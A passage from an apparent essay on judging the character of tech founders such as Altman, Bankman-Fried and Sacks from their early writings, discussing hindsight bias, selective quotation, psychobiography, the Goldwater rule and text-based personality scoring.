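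Hao accurately quotes what Altman wrote, but the quotation's position affects how people read it. At the front of a history of OpenAI, a remark he made two years before the company existed looks like a statement of what he intended to do. Readers who expect religion also tend to find more of it. Parry, who admired the book, compared Altman's 2024 prediction of "massive prosperity" to a street preacher handing out pamphlets about the rapture, though she allowed that it could be plain marketing. Chief executives in many industries predict great things from their products.

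Hao was less exact in interviews. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, rebroadcast in July 2026, she said that Altman "cited" the saying and gave his reflection as "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company". In Masters of Scale's *How today’s AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, she called it a quote that he "found" as a young entrepreneur. In a video excerpted in Zoethical's *Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, she said he "quotes someone else". Each time she indicated that the saying was not originally his, but she didn't name Lu or mention pivots.

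The version she gave to Democracy Now! reverses Altman's thought. He was describing founders who have a mission and end up with a company, whereas in her version somebody wants a religion and chooses a company as the way to get one. She was probably speaking from memory, and it would be unfair to hold a conversation to the standard of a printed book.

Calfkicker's *Before OpenAI, Sam Altman Argued the Most Powerful Companies Function Like Religions* printed the reworded sentence in quotation marks as Altman's own text. The site did not mention Lu. It called the saying "prophetic" and attributed to Hao the claim that Altman "deliberately applied this framework" when he founded OpenAI. In the interview, Hao said that Altman gave OpenAI a mission because he couldn't compete with Google on money, and then brought up the quotation that opens her book. Calfkicker inferred from this that Altman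 had worked from the saying, which Hao did not say.

With the credit restored, a reader can still infer that Altman found the saying interesting enough to repeat and did not object to it. He also believed, or at least told founders, that the biggest companies start from conviction. He probably understood how useful a mission can be, although the 2015 emails about attracting talent to OpenAI are more direct evidence of that. The post does not support the claim that he wanted followers or ranked himself among the founders of religions.

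The comparison was not unusual in his circle. A year later, in *Zero to One*, Peter Thiel likened the best start-ups to slightly less extreme cults. If most people who advised founders at the time would have agreed with Altman's remark, it is little evidence for or against any trait that might set him apart from them.

An admirer could reply with an October 2026 post on X, quoted in Reece (2026), in which Altman said he was "very uncomfortable" with people giving AI models religious force or surrendering human judgment to them, and called this a safety issue. This doesn't contradict the earlier post, which was about what drives founders, not how people treat software. He also made the later statement while heading a company that sells such models, when he had good reason to sound responsible. Someone who searched his writing for "religion" would find both statements and could use them to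 support opposite portraits of him.

### Bankman-Fried's blog

In 2012, when Bankman-Fried was about 20 and studying physics, he published a post called "The Fetishization of the Old", as Rickard noted in *Black Swan by Shakespeare*. He argued that Shakespeare was unlikely to be the greatest writer. He wrote that about half the people born since 1600 were born in the past hundred years, and that Europe in Shakespeare's time had perhaps ten million literate people, while the Western world now has upwards of a billion. He concluded that the "Bayesian priors" were "pretty damning" and that he shouldn't need to say more.

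If every literate person in his two groups had the same chance of being the greatest writer, the chance that the greatest belonged to Shakespeare's group would be 10 million out of 1,010 million, or about 1%. But that is only the prior, and the plays are evidence. A likelihood ratio of 100 would make the odds even. Rickard objected more simply that unlikely things happen. The original argument is clever but incomplete, as arguments in student blogs often are.

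Hardly anyone paid attention to the passage until Michael Lewis quoted it in *Going Infinite*, his biography of Bankman-Fried, published in October 2023 as the fraud trial began. According to New Savanna's *In partial defense of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), people on X shared the extract as evidence of "some sort of deep deficiency". The blogger was willing to believe that Bankman-Fried was deeply flawed but thought he had raised a serious question about how Shakespeare came to be ranked above everyone else. UnHerd (2023) also thought the argument deserved an answer on its merits. Rushton discussed it too, in *Population and artistic genius*, after finding it on another blog that had taken it from Lewis. A reader of The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, thought Bankman-Fried was "surely right" on the main point.

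People with no connection to FTX found Bankman-Fried's argument about Shakespeare reasonable, or at least worth discussing, so holding such a view can't be a distinctive mark of someone who steals. Those who took the passage as a sign of his character didn't ask how often harmless students write the same kind of thing. He had made the opposite mistake, relying on a base rate and giving too little weight to the evidence of the plays.

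Bankman-Fried's posts on ethics are more relevant. The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX*, an essay written after the exchange collapsed, quoted his 2012 declaration, "I am a utilitarian", meaning that he thought the right action is the one with the best total consequences. The essay argued that he had been "crystal clear" about his beliefs for years. It also described leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, digging up their own old statements that causing harm is wrong even for a good result. They had encouraged Bankman-Fried and wanted to show that they had never taught him otherwise. They may well have meant what they wrote, but statements people pick to clear themselves need to be discounted as much as those a critic picks to condemn them.

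In an online discussion in May 2012, Bankman-Fried wrote that he could go around stealing from people who would spend their money less usefully than he would, but that this "wouldn't be the utilitarian thing to do" because he might end up in jail. He thought stealing is almost never justified in practice, since society attaches heavy consequences to it. He still held that a person should ultimately be an act utilitarian, which means judging each act by its own consequences and treating rules as shortcuts.

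A reader in 2012 could not have predicted from this passage that he would commit fraud, because taken literally it explained why he wouldn't steal. The reader could have predicted, more narrowly, that his honesty would depend on his estimate of the consequences and might fail if he thought he could avoid them. He had no company or customers in 2012, but that prediction would have been useful to anyone who later had to decide whether to let him handle other people's money unsupervised.

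Even a fairly suspicious reader would have had to estimate a low chance of fraud. Suppose that one in 1,000 students like him later commits a major fraud, and that those who do are five times as likely as the others to have written such a passage. Both numbers are invented, and a ratio of five is generous given how many students call themselves utilitarians. The chance of fraud then rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. That is enough reason to remember the passage but not to accuse him, since about 199 of every 200 students who wrote something like it would never commit a major fraud.

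Later evidence was much stronger. Caroline Ellison, who had run Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified in 2023 that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing worked within utilitarianism. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but she was describing things he had told her while they worked together. Readers who know about her testimony can easily see the same attitude in the 2012 discussion, though without it they would see a student who has worked out that theft isn't worth it.

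### How knowing the outcome changes the reading

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In the first experiment, students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group had no information about how the war ended. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had happened, and asked them to estimate from the account how likely each outcome had been.

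Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among students who didn't know the ending and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Since all the students had read the same account, the difference came from what Fischhoff told them about the ending. He also asked which details in the account mattered most, and their answers depended on which ending they had been given. A reader who knows that FTX collapsed will think the collapse was more predictable and will pick out different sentences as important, which affects what they quote.

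In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They still gave higher probabilities to the outcome he had reported, so a biographer can't remove the effect just by trying to be fair.

The finding has held up well. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. Asking people to explain how events could have gone the other way reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

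These experiments dealt with wars and similar events, not with judging a person from a blog post. The students moved only from 34% to 57%, so hindsight alone would not turn a meaningless passage into an obvious confession. Hindsight also affects flattering readings. Anyone who calls Altman's repetition of a saying "prophetic" knows what became of OpenAI, and would probably not have chosen that word in 2013.

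### The arithmetic of searching

Hindsight influences how people read a passage once they have it. A separate problem is that a long enough search will find a bad passage in almost anyone's work. Suppose that a harmless author has a 2% chance, in each passage, of writing something that sounds damning. The chance that one passage sounds fine is 0.98, and the chance that 200 independent passages all sound fine is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 1.8%. The chance of at least one damning passage is therefore

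1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

The result depends heavily on how much the author wrote:

| Independent passages | Chance of at least one that sounds damning | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 35 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 |
| 200 | 98% | 4 |
| 370 | 99.9% | 7.4 |

The last row shows roughly how many passages the length of *Successful people* would fit in the Hugging Face collection. The 2% is invented, since nobody has measured the real rate, but even at half that rate a search of 200 passages would succeed 87% of the time. A search is more likely to succeed with a founder who wrote a lot than with one who wrote little, whatever their characters are like.

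Suppose that 2% of an ordinary author's passages sound damning, compared with 6% for an author who has the bad trait. If a reader draws one passage at random and it sounds damning, the likelihood ratio is 3, which is useful evidence. If a critic finds the same passage by searching all 200 and reports only that a damning one exists, the ratio is about 1.02, because the search would almost certainly have succeeded with either author.

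Counting the damning passages recovers the lost information. In 200 passages, the harmless author would produce four on average and the author with the trait would produce twelve. A count of exactly twelve is about 210 times as probable if the author has the trait, while a count of exactly four is more than 40 times as probable if the author is harmless. With these rates, a critic who printed only the four terrible sentences from 200 passages would be presenting them as evidence of the trait, even though a count of four favors the harmless author.

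These figures assume that the passages are independent, and real passages aren't. An angry writer may produce ten harsh paragraphs in one evening and none for the rest of the year. If the 200 passages came from 20 posts of ten, and either all or none of the passages in each post sounded damning, the chance of finding at least one that did would fall from 98% to about 33%. If either all 200 sounded damning or none did, the chance would be 2%. Writers also differ in style. Suppose half of all harmless writers never sound damning and the other half do in 4% of their passages. The average is still 2%, but a search would find a damning-sounding passage for only about half of the harmless writers.

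Clustering therefore makes 98% an upper limit for one critic with one accusation. But critics usually have several accusations available, and one who would accept proof of arrogance, greed, dishonesty, coldness or fanaticism has five chances with each post. If each accusation independently has a 2% chance of fitting a post, even the 20 clustered posts yield at least one hit 87% of the time. Thousands of people may also be searching at once, each with a different idea of what sounds bad, and the public sees whichever extract spreads furthest. On X, that extract was Bankman-Fried's argument about Shakespeare, although his discussion of theft had far more to do with what he later did.

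### A fairer test

The simplest remedy is to settle the question before reading. A biographer who wants to know whether a founder resists oversight can first write down what would count as a sign of it, what would count against it, and which texts to read. An arrogant remark about literature would then not answer the question. Reading all of the founder's writing, or a random sample of it, shows how often each kind of evidence appears, which a search for quotations does not. Reading the complete post around each passage would also have stopped anyone from crediting Altman with a saying he had only heard from Lu.

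Comparing a founder with other founders is harder but more informative. To learn whether a utilitarian blog is a warning sign, a researcher needs to look at utilitarian bloggers who later ran companies honestly as well as the one who didn't. For Altman's post, the researcher would look at other people who described start-ups as religions or cults and later ran large companies. The researcher should choose the comparison group by a rule, such as the same years and the same kind of text, because cases picked from memory will mostly be famous disasters.

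Hiding the writers' names helps keep hindsight from influencing how readers judge a passage. In a small test, a researcher could mix Bankman-Fried's Shakespeare passage with 19 passages of similar length by other students of the time who used statistics to argue against received opinion, and remove every clue to who wrote them. Readers would then say which of the 20 writers later committed fraud. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. If readers who don't recognize the passage do no better than that, they can't detect the deep deficiency that people on X saw in it.

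A full study would need many founders and an outcome that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as a court's finding that the founder deceived customers or investors. The researcher would draw perhaps 20 passages at random from what each founder wrote before taking office, and remove names, companies and dates. Several raters would then independently estimate the probability of the bad outcome for each founder. The researcher could grade them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't:

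Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If 20% of the founders had the bad outcome, a rater who ignored the texts and predicted 20% for every founder would score 0.16. The early writings would help only if raters who read them reliably scored below that.

Such a study would have to be large. In the invented example of the boastful essays, 60% of the founders who resisted oversight had written one, compared with 40% of the others. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 97 founders of each kind. The eight founders whose writings people argue about most are far too few, and only one of them has a fraud conviction. Researchers could include founders from other industries, but the results would be less relevant to AI.

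No published study appears to have tested founders' early writings against their later conduct in this way. Doing so is difficult partly because the most interesting passages are now the hardest to disguise. Anyone who has read *Empire of AI* would recognize Altman's remark about religion with his name removed, and a language model used as a rater was probably trained on both the remark and the commentary on it. Researchers would have to ask every human rater whether a passage looked familiar, discard the ratings where it did, and rely mostly on ordinary posts that nobody has quoted.

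## How biographers and critics infer character

Even a fairly chosen passage has to be interpreted. Journalists, biographers and psychologists use different methods and evidence to infer a founder's character from his words, and their conclusions differ in how easily others could disprove them.

### Reading everything a founder published

Adam Rogers, a journalist at Business Insider, read hundreds of thousands of words by Altman and concluded that they amount to a creed of certainty and scale. The texts are public, so anyone can check his conclusion.

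Altman's January 2019 essay *How To Be Successful*, which gives 13 pieces of advice, clearly supports the part about scale. He recommended "adding another zero" to whatever a person uses to measure success, and wrote that he always wants his next project to be one that could "make the rest of my career look like a footnote".

The evidence for certainty is more mixed, because Altman admired it in others but expected to be wrong often. He wrote that the most successful people he knew believed in themselves "almost to the point of delusion", and he recalled the look of absolute certainty on Musk's face when Musk talked about sending rockets to Mars. But Rogers leaves out "Self-belief must be balanced with self-awareness", which comes from the same part of the essay. Altman went on to say that he tries to listen to criticism assuming it is true, and then decides whether to act on it. He also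 mentioned luck five times, and gave the entrepreneur's motto as "I will fail many times, and I will be really right once".

The missing sentence doesn't refute Rogers. One caution in a long essay about boldness may be mostly a formality, and a reader of the whole essay would still take its message to be that boldness is rewarded. But people who know the essay only through Rogers can't judge how much weight to give the caution.

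Reading everything a writer has published shows their recurring opinions and public manner. But Altman could have published the same 13 pieces of advice whether or not he listens to criticism in meetings, and to find out whether he does, someone has to talk to the people who were there.

### Biography with and without the subject's help

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and Karen Hao both published books about Altman in 2025. Hagey's *The Optimist* drew on more than 200 interviews, according to its publisher, or more than 250, according to a library catalogue, which lists Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors among the interviewees. Altman cooperated with her. Hao interviewed more than 260 people for *Empire of AI*, according to Big Think, and more than 90 of them were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to The Nation (2025). She had spent three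 days inside the company in August 2019, she said in PBS's *New book Empire of AI investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*. She says OpenAI promised for months to cooperate with the book but never did. Altman wrote on X that the company had taken part in only two books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance, and complained that some people were "intent on twisting things".

Biographers can get a skewed picture with or without the subject's cooperation. If he cooperates, a biographer can ask what he meant by an old post, but the subject may just repeat the account he already gives in public. Hagey's title, *The Optimist*, names a trait that Altman recommended in 2019, when he wrote that he had never met a very successful pessimist. Her portrait and his essay agree on this, but if both go back to Altman, they aren't fully independent evidence. Family and teachers who knew him before he wrote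 for the public are a better check, though they may be fond of him. A biographer without cooperation doesn't have to keep the subject's goodwill, but she hears more from people who have left the company, some because they had fallen out with him.

The two books also use Altman's words differently. In the biography that starts with his childhood in St. Louis, a blog post is one source among hundreds, tied to a particular year. Hao is writing about an ideology as much as a man, so she uses his remarks to illustrate how people in his industry think. She does this with the line about religion that opens her book, and again in the chapter *Gods and Demons*, which quotes Altman comparing San Francisco with suburban St. Louis. He said nobody in suburban St. Louis would walk past a person who had collapsed in the street. He blamed the technology industry for many of San Francisco's problems and said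 most people choose not to think about them because they are so hard. Hao concludes that he came close to a contradiction without ever fully acknowledging it, since he thought safe general AI could be built but found the city's housing crisis "too tough to tackle".

In the words Hao quotes, however, Altman says that other people find the housing crisis too hard to think about, and he criticizes his own industry for this. He does not call the crisis too tough to tackle. Hao may have had other remarks in mind, but on this quotation alone, it is about as reasonable to credit him with candor as to accuse him of avoiding the issue. Her argument about the industry is stronger because it doesn't depend on what Altman privately believed.

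### Following an idea through a career

In *The Venture Alchemists* (2024), Rob Lalka, who teaches business at Tulane University, follows founders' ideas from their student years into their companies and their politics. One of his main texts is *The Diversity Myth*, which Peter Thiel and David Sacks published in 1995, when Thiel was about 27 and Sacks about 23. They argued that Stanford, in the name of diversity, had replaced serious teaching with politics and punished people who disagreed. They also wrote that an accusation of date rape might reflect only later regret.

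That last passage drew attention again in October 2016, shortly after the news that Thiel was giving $1.25 million to support Donald Trump's campaign. Thiel told Forbes that the book contained insensitive and crudely argued statements and that he was sorry for them. Sacks told Recode, a news site, that he was embarrassed by some of his former views. Both men apologized when the book was causing them trouble, so the apologies are weak evidence that their views had changed. But few people apologize for a 20-year-old book before somebody brings it up, so the timing isn't evidence of insincerity either.

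The apologies also didn't cover the whole book. Thiel regretted certain statements, but in 2023 he published an essay in *The New Criterion* under the book's title, again criticizing the politics of diversity. Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, and Sacks then campaigned against what he called "woke AI". In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying language models with doctrines of diversity built in. A reader of the 1995 book could have guessed which side Sacks would take.

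This is a real success for Lalka's method, but only in predicting opinions. Many Republicans who had written nothing at Stanford supported the same order, so the book adds little to what Sacks's party already suggested. It is also poor evidence about temperament or character, because people can hold one view of campus politics for 30 years whether they are honest or dishonest, calm or anxious. Judging Sacks's character would require knowing how he treated people who disagreed with him when he had power over them.

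### Psychobiography

Psychobiography, the use of psychological theory to explain an individual life, began with a famous mistake, which Kőváry describes in *Psychobiography as a method. The revival of studying lives*. In 1910 Sigmund Freud published an essay on Leonardo da Vinci built around a note in which Leonardo recalled a bird coming to his cradle and striking his mouth with its tail. Leonardo called the bird a *nibio*, a kite, but a biography by Dmitry Merezhkovsky, one of Freud's main sources, mistranslated the word as "vulture." With the help of Egyptian mythology, Freud drew from the note an account of Leonardo's sexual development, which he thought had shaped Leonardo's art and science.

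Defenders of Freud reply that the bird's species makes no difference to what the fantasy meant to Leonardo. That may be true, but the Egyptian parallels were about vultures, so they fail once the translation is corrected. Kőváry reports that present-day psychobiographers think Freud made a more basic error in the essay by resting so much on a "single cue".

Freud also misjudged Leonardo's painting of the Virgin Mary sitting on her mother's lap. He connected the scene with Leonardo's upbringing, first by his own mother and then by his father's wife. The art historian Meyer Schapiro answered in 1956 that the arrangement was more common at the time than Freud supposed. If painters who had grown up with one mother were painting the same scene, we can't infer much about Leonardo's childhood from it.

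The American psychologist Irving Alexander tried to make the choice of evidence more systematic. In *Personology* (1989), he treated the story people tell about their own lives as the most important material to interpret, and he proposed nine signs that a passage in it matters. Researchers still use these signs, and *Heroic Death*, a 2025 study of Jacques de Molay, the last head of the Knights Templar, applied all nine. Another recent study, *Ferdinand Karl Piëch*, applied psychobiography to a business leader, the engineer who ran Volkswagen.

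An interpreter using these signs chooses a question, marks the passages in letters, diaries and interviews where a sign appears, and then interprets those passages using a theory. *Austen's Rainbow*, Botha's (2021) thesis on Jane Austen's career, explains the signs with examples. Austen opened *Northanger Abbey* with a notice complaining that a publisher had bought the manuscript years earlier and never published it. Because the notice comes first, it is a case of primacy, and Botha infers from it that Austen felt exploited. Botha cites a little experimental support for this sign, a 2013 study in which Demorest and Gleckel found that the themes of people's first reported memories were still important to them a month later. But a month is a short time, and a theme can be important to someone without explaining what they do.

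Another of Botha's examples shows that the signs can mislead, because they can pick out an interesting sentence without indicating its tone. In a letter of September 1814, Austen wrote that she did not like Walter Scott and that he was taking the bread out of other people's mouths. Botha counts this as negation, a forceful denial, and concludes that she envied him. But Austen was joking. She complained that Scott had no business writing novels, especially good ones, and added that she did not mean to like *Waverley* if she could help it, but feared she must. There may well be some envy in the joke.

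### Altman's essays and the nine signs

The table applies the nine signs to two of Altman's posts, *How To Be Successful* and *The Strength of Being Misunderstood*. In the second, a short post from 2020, Altman answered a founder who had asked how to stop caring what other people think. He was already running OpenAI when he wrote it, so it serves only for comparison.

| Sign | What the interpreter looks for | A candidate in the two essays |
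|---|---|---|
| Primacy | What comes first | Founders usually start out wanting money and end up wanting to create something important (2019) |
| Frequency | What keeps coming back | The phrase "most people", nine times in 2019 and three times in 2020 |
| Uniqueness | What stands out as singular | The wish for a project that turns his earlier career into a footnote (2019) |
| Negation | Forceful denial | A borrowed line from Coco Chanel, telling a critic that she doesn't think about him at all (2020) |
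| Emphasis | What the writer stresses, or oddly plays down | His statement that he was "born incredibly lucky", in a footnote (2019) |
| Omission | What a reader would expect but can't find | OpenAI, which he had co-founded and would soon lead (2019) |
| Error | Slips and distortions of fact | The claim that people who vow to keep going, and mean it, almost always succeed (2019) |
| Isolation | What doesn't fit its surroundings | "I used to hate criticism of any sort and actively avoided it" (2019) |
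| Incompletion | A story without its ending | Three trips that made his career, with no word of where he went or whom he met (2019) |

A hostile interpreter could conclude from Altman's early writings that he divides people into a majority who waste their time and copy each other, and a few who bend the world to their will. On this reading, he thinks determination nearly always wins because he has mostly met people who succeeded. The interpreter could add that Altman tells his readers critics will look foolish in the history books, and that he doesn't mention the meetings that made his career.

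A friendly interpreter could use the same table to describe Altman as someone who starts by saying that people outgrow the wish for money, admits a weakness he didn't need to mention, and says he would not be where he is without luck. On this reading, he left out OpenAI because he was writing to give everyone advice, not to advertise his own project.

The signs direct attention to certain passages, but the interpreter still has to decide what each passage means and which portrait is right. Omission gives the interpreter the most freedom, because every text leaves out nearly everything. Error is only slightly more reliable. Botha treats Austen's misspellings as significant, but few people would want to judge Altman's character by his typing "lead" instead of "led" in the 2019 essay.

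The 2020 post has the same ambiguity. Altman wrote that the most impressive people he knows care a great deal about what others think, but over a very long time, and that being misunderstood is a strength "as long as you are right". Someone who remembers only the title may take it as permission to ignore critics. The condition about being right makes the advice sensible but hard to apply, because anyone stubborn enough to need the warning already believes he is right. Altman gave no way to find out before the history books are written. In somebody who makes decisions about powerful AI, that gap is more serious than any trait read into the post, since other people may have to live with the mistake in the meantime.

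### The conventions of start-up advice

Schapiro's objection to Freud applies to Altman too. Advice for entrepreneurs praises boldness, persistence and independent thinking almost by definition, because few people would read it if it recommended caution. Readers therefore can't tell from the tone alone which writers are arrogant.

*How To Be Successful* contains several ideas that were common in Altman's circle, such as the idea that people get rich by owning things that grow in value, not from salaries. A post on Y Combinator's *notes for the new year* makes nearly the same point and includes the same childhood misconception about high salaries. Like Altman, it also tells readers to ask for what they want even though the answer will usually be no. If a colleague wrote the post, the resemblance supports the view that the advice is conventional, but if Altman wrote it, the repetition counts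 as frequency under Alexander's method. An interpreter needs to establish who wrote the post before using it as evidence.

Other people also contributed to the 2019 essay. Altman thanked 16 people for reviewing drafts, including Brockman, Zilis and Thiel, and the investor Lachy Groom "for help writing it". He warned readers against "mimetic" behavior, which means wanting things because others want them. Thiel had popularized this idea, from the French thinker René Girard, among founders. An interpreter who took the word as a clue to Altman's mind might be detecting Thiel's influence instead.

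The passages that convention doesn't explain are therefore the most informative. An advice writer doesn't need to confess that he used to hate criticism, or to say that he owes his position to luck. But the footnote about luck may have other explanations. It reproduces Altman's reply to a comment on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, so he may have been answering an objection, and by 2019 successful people often acknowledged their privilege in public. The remark about criticism has no such obvious explanation, and it fits his description of himself in 2026 as "conflict-averse". Two admissions seven years apart are reasonable evidence that he dislikes confrontation, though both come from Altman himself.

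### Too many explanations

Vincent van Gogh cut off all or part of his ear in Arles in December 1888 and took it to a woman at a brothel. In a 1981 paper, the psychologist William McKinley Runyan collected 13 of other writers' explanations. One was that Van Gogh was upset by his brother Theo's engagement and by his quarrels with the painter Paul Gauguin. Another was that he was influenced by the bullfights he had seen in Arles, where a victorious matador receives the bull's ear and may present it to a lady. Other writers connected the act with newspaper reports about Jack the Ripper, with the scene in Gethsemane where Peter cuts off a servant's ear, or with voices that Van Gogh was trying to silence.

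Each explanation fits some of the facts, and several could be true at once, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. A writer who stops at the first satisfying story won't see how many others fit as well. Runyan compared the 13 explanations by asking which also accounted for other things Van Gogh did. Van Gogh had further breakdowns around the time of Theo's marriage and the birth of Theo's child, which supports the explanation that he feared losing his brother's care but not the one about the matador.

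Psychobiographers have adopted some safeguards since then. *The Meaning of Life and Death in the Eyes of Frankl* (Mayer, Krasovska and Fouché, 2021), a study of the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, used triangulation, comparing several sources, several analysts and more than one theory. Triangulating sources is clearly useful, but adding theories helps less, because two flexible theories can both fit whatever the subject did. *The comforter‐in‐chief*, a study of Joe Biden, went further by registering its steps in advance, so that its author could not quietly change the procedure to suit what he found. It treated campaign autobiographies as always self-serving but still revealing.

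Others set a more modest goal. *The Episodic Man*, on Donald Trump, argues that a psychological biography succeeds if it helps readers understand the person better, and that it may also suggest ideas for other researchers to test. That is a reasonable aim for a book, but readers can feel that they understand someone better because the story is good, as Freud's readers presumably did.

### How witnesses and conduct decide between readings

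Runyan's approach also works for founders. If two readings of a text lead to different expectations about something outside it, a biographer can check which expectation is met. Altman's advice that "you get truly rich by owning things" might express his own strongest motive, or simply what he had learned about money. His decision to go without OpenAI shares favors the second reading. The choice was easier for him than for most people because he already had money from other investments, but it is still stronger evidence than anything in the essay's wording.

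His statement that he now listens to criticism can be checked in the same way. He showed the essay to 16 people before publishing it, which supports the statement slightly, but most of them were friends, investors or colleagues, and criticism of a draft is easy to take. Helen Toner's testimony that he resisted oversight is evidence against it, and concerns a situation in which criticism could have cost him his job. But she had voted to dismiss him, so she had a reason to remember his conduct at its worst. Minutes, emails or the recollections of someone with no stake in the dispute would help settle the question.

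Corroboration can be powerful, but only if the witnesses are independent. Suppose, as in the invented example of the boastful essays, that 20% of founders resist oversight and that a boastful essay has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that a colleague's complaint is three times as likely if the founder really does resist oversight. The essay and two independent complaints together give

0.25 × 1.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 3.4

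which is a probability of about 77%. If the second colleague is only repeating what the first one told him, his complaint adds nothing, and the probability is about 53%. The number of interviews behind a book doesn't show which of these situations the biographer was in.

Hao's own account explains why this is a problem at OpenAI. *Gods and Demons* describes a split in and around the company between "Doomers", who feared that AI could destroy humanity, and "Boomers", who wanted to build it as fast as possible. Many people couldn't tell which side Altman was on. The more charitable thought he had the difficult job of representing everybody in the company, but many Doomers came to see him as a manipulator and a pathological liar. According to Hao, Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft and to his apparent compulsion to tell people what they wanted to hear.

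The two camps may have been describing the same behavior. A chief executive who sounds sympathetic to everyone will look like a mediator to some and a liar to others. Ten Doomers who had discussed Altman with one another for years would not be ten independent witnesses, and neither would ten loyal employees. Agreement between people from opposing camps is stronger evidence than agreement within one. Comparing what Altman told two people about the same decision, and checking whether both statements could have been true, is more useful than counting witnesses.

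Critics can also mistake two accounts of the same event for evidence of a pattern. *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, an essay in The Common Reader (the Washington University in St. Louis journal, not the newsletter of the same name), discusses how hungry for power Altman is. It cites Hao's report that Altman, speaking on stage, named *The Mind of Napoleon* as his favorite read of the previous year. He called Napoleon a deeply flawed human being but impressive. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), which the economist Tyler Cowen recorded with Altman before an audience in San Francisco, also covers Napoleon's "underrated skill". A critic would have to check that the two accounts describe different events before treating them as evidence of a recurring fascination. Even a recurring fascination would not by itself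 show a desire for power, since many people read about Napoleon without wanting to rule anyone.

### The Goldwater survey

Psychiatrists have had to face these problems in public. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, 657 said he was, and 571 said they didn't know enough to answer. The magazine announced on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered him unfit, and it printed pages of their comments, some of which called him paranoid or compared him to Hitler.

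The 1,189 were fewer than 10% of the psychiatrists the magazine asked, and those who felt strongly about Goldwater were presumably more likely to reply. Among those who gave a definite answer, 64% thought him unfit and 36% thought him fit. Hardly any of them had ever examined him. They had the same training and had seen much the same news coverage, so much of their disagreement may have come from their politics.

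Goldwater lost the election and sued for libel. As a public figure, he had to prove that the magazine had published falsehoods knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. He showed that its publisher, Ralph Ginzburg, had settled on his conclusion early and had altered some of the psychiatrists' replies. In 1968 a jury awarded Goldwater $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the award the next year, and in 1970 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

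In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what people now call the Goldwater rule. Under the rule, psychiatrists may explain psychiatric questions to the public in general terms, but it is unethical for them to give a professional opinion about a public figure without examining that person and getting permission to speak. In 2017, during Trump's first term, the association clarified that the rule covers any professional opinion about a person's behavior or mental state, even one without a diagnosis. The rule applies to the association's members but not to journalists, biographers or rival founders.

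Supporters of the rule argue that assessment at a distance, judging someone's personality from texts and records without examining the person, is too unreliable to carry medical authority. A wrong diagnosis can do lasting harm to someone who never agreed to be a patient, and patients may lose trust in psychiatrists who diagnose strangers on television. In a thesis on profiles of terrorists and hostile political leaders, Geoghegan (2016) describes a typical error he calls "clinical parallelism", in which the profiler finds a clinical case that resembles the subject in some respects and imposes its whole pattern on him, regardless of his own history and circumstances.

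Opponents of the rule answer that an examination is not always the best evidence. In a 2018 article, the psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam pointed out that people can mislead an interviewer, and that reports from those who know them well, together with a long public record, may sometimes reveal more. Others think psychiatrists have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader. Bandy Lee, a psychiatrist then at Yale, edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017) on that principle. Opponents also complain that the rule silences those who know most about mental illness while everyone else can speculate. Psychiatrists already write assessments without an interview for courts, insurers and governments, although the association replies that the authority overseeing such work limits how the results may be used.

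The case for the rule seems stronger than the case against it for founders, though Lilienfeld and his colleagues are right that a good record can be better than an interview. A founder's blog alone isn't that kind of record, and the two-to-one split over Goldwater suggests that trained readers would disagree about it. The duty to warn is also easier to meet without a diagnosis. "Pathological liar" sounds like a medical finding, but Hao was reporting what Altman's opponents thought of him, and no doctor had said it. If a former director says that Altman told the board something untrue on a certain date, others can check that claim against documents. A board deciding whether to trust him would learn more from that claim than from the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis were correct.

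## How personality is scored from text

The psychiatrists who disagreed about Goldwater each applied their own judgement to the same news coverage. Software applies one procedure to every author, so its scores depend less on who is reading. Researchers test the scores' validity, meaning how closely they track a trait, by comparing them with an independent measure of it. They usually report the result as a correlation, r, which is 1 when two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

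### The Big Five

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits on which everyone falls somewhere between a low and a high extreme. Van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman (2021), in *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Openness to experience: curiosity, imagination and an open mind
- Conscientiousness: order, persistence and responsibility
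- Extraversion: sociability, energy and assertiveness
- Agreeableness: concern for other people and for getting on with them
- Neuroticism: a tendency to feel negative emotions, as opposed to staying calm

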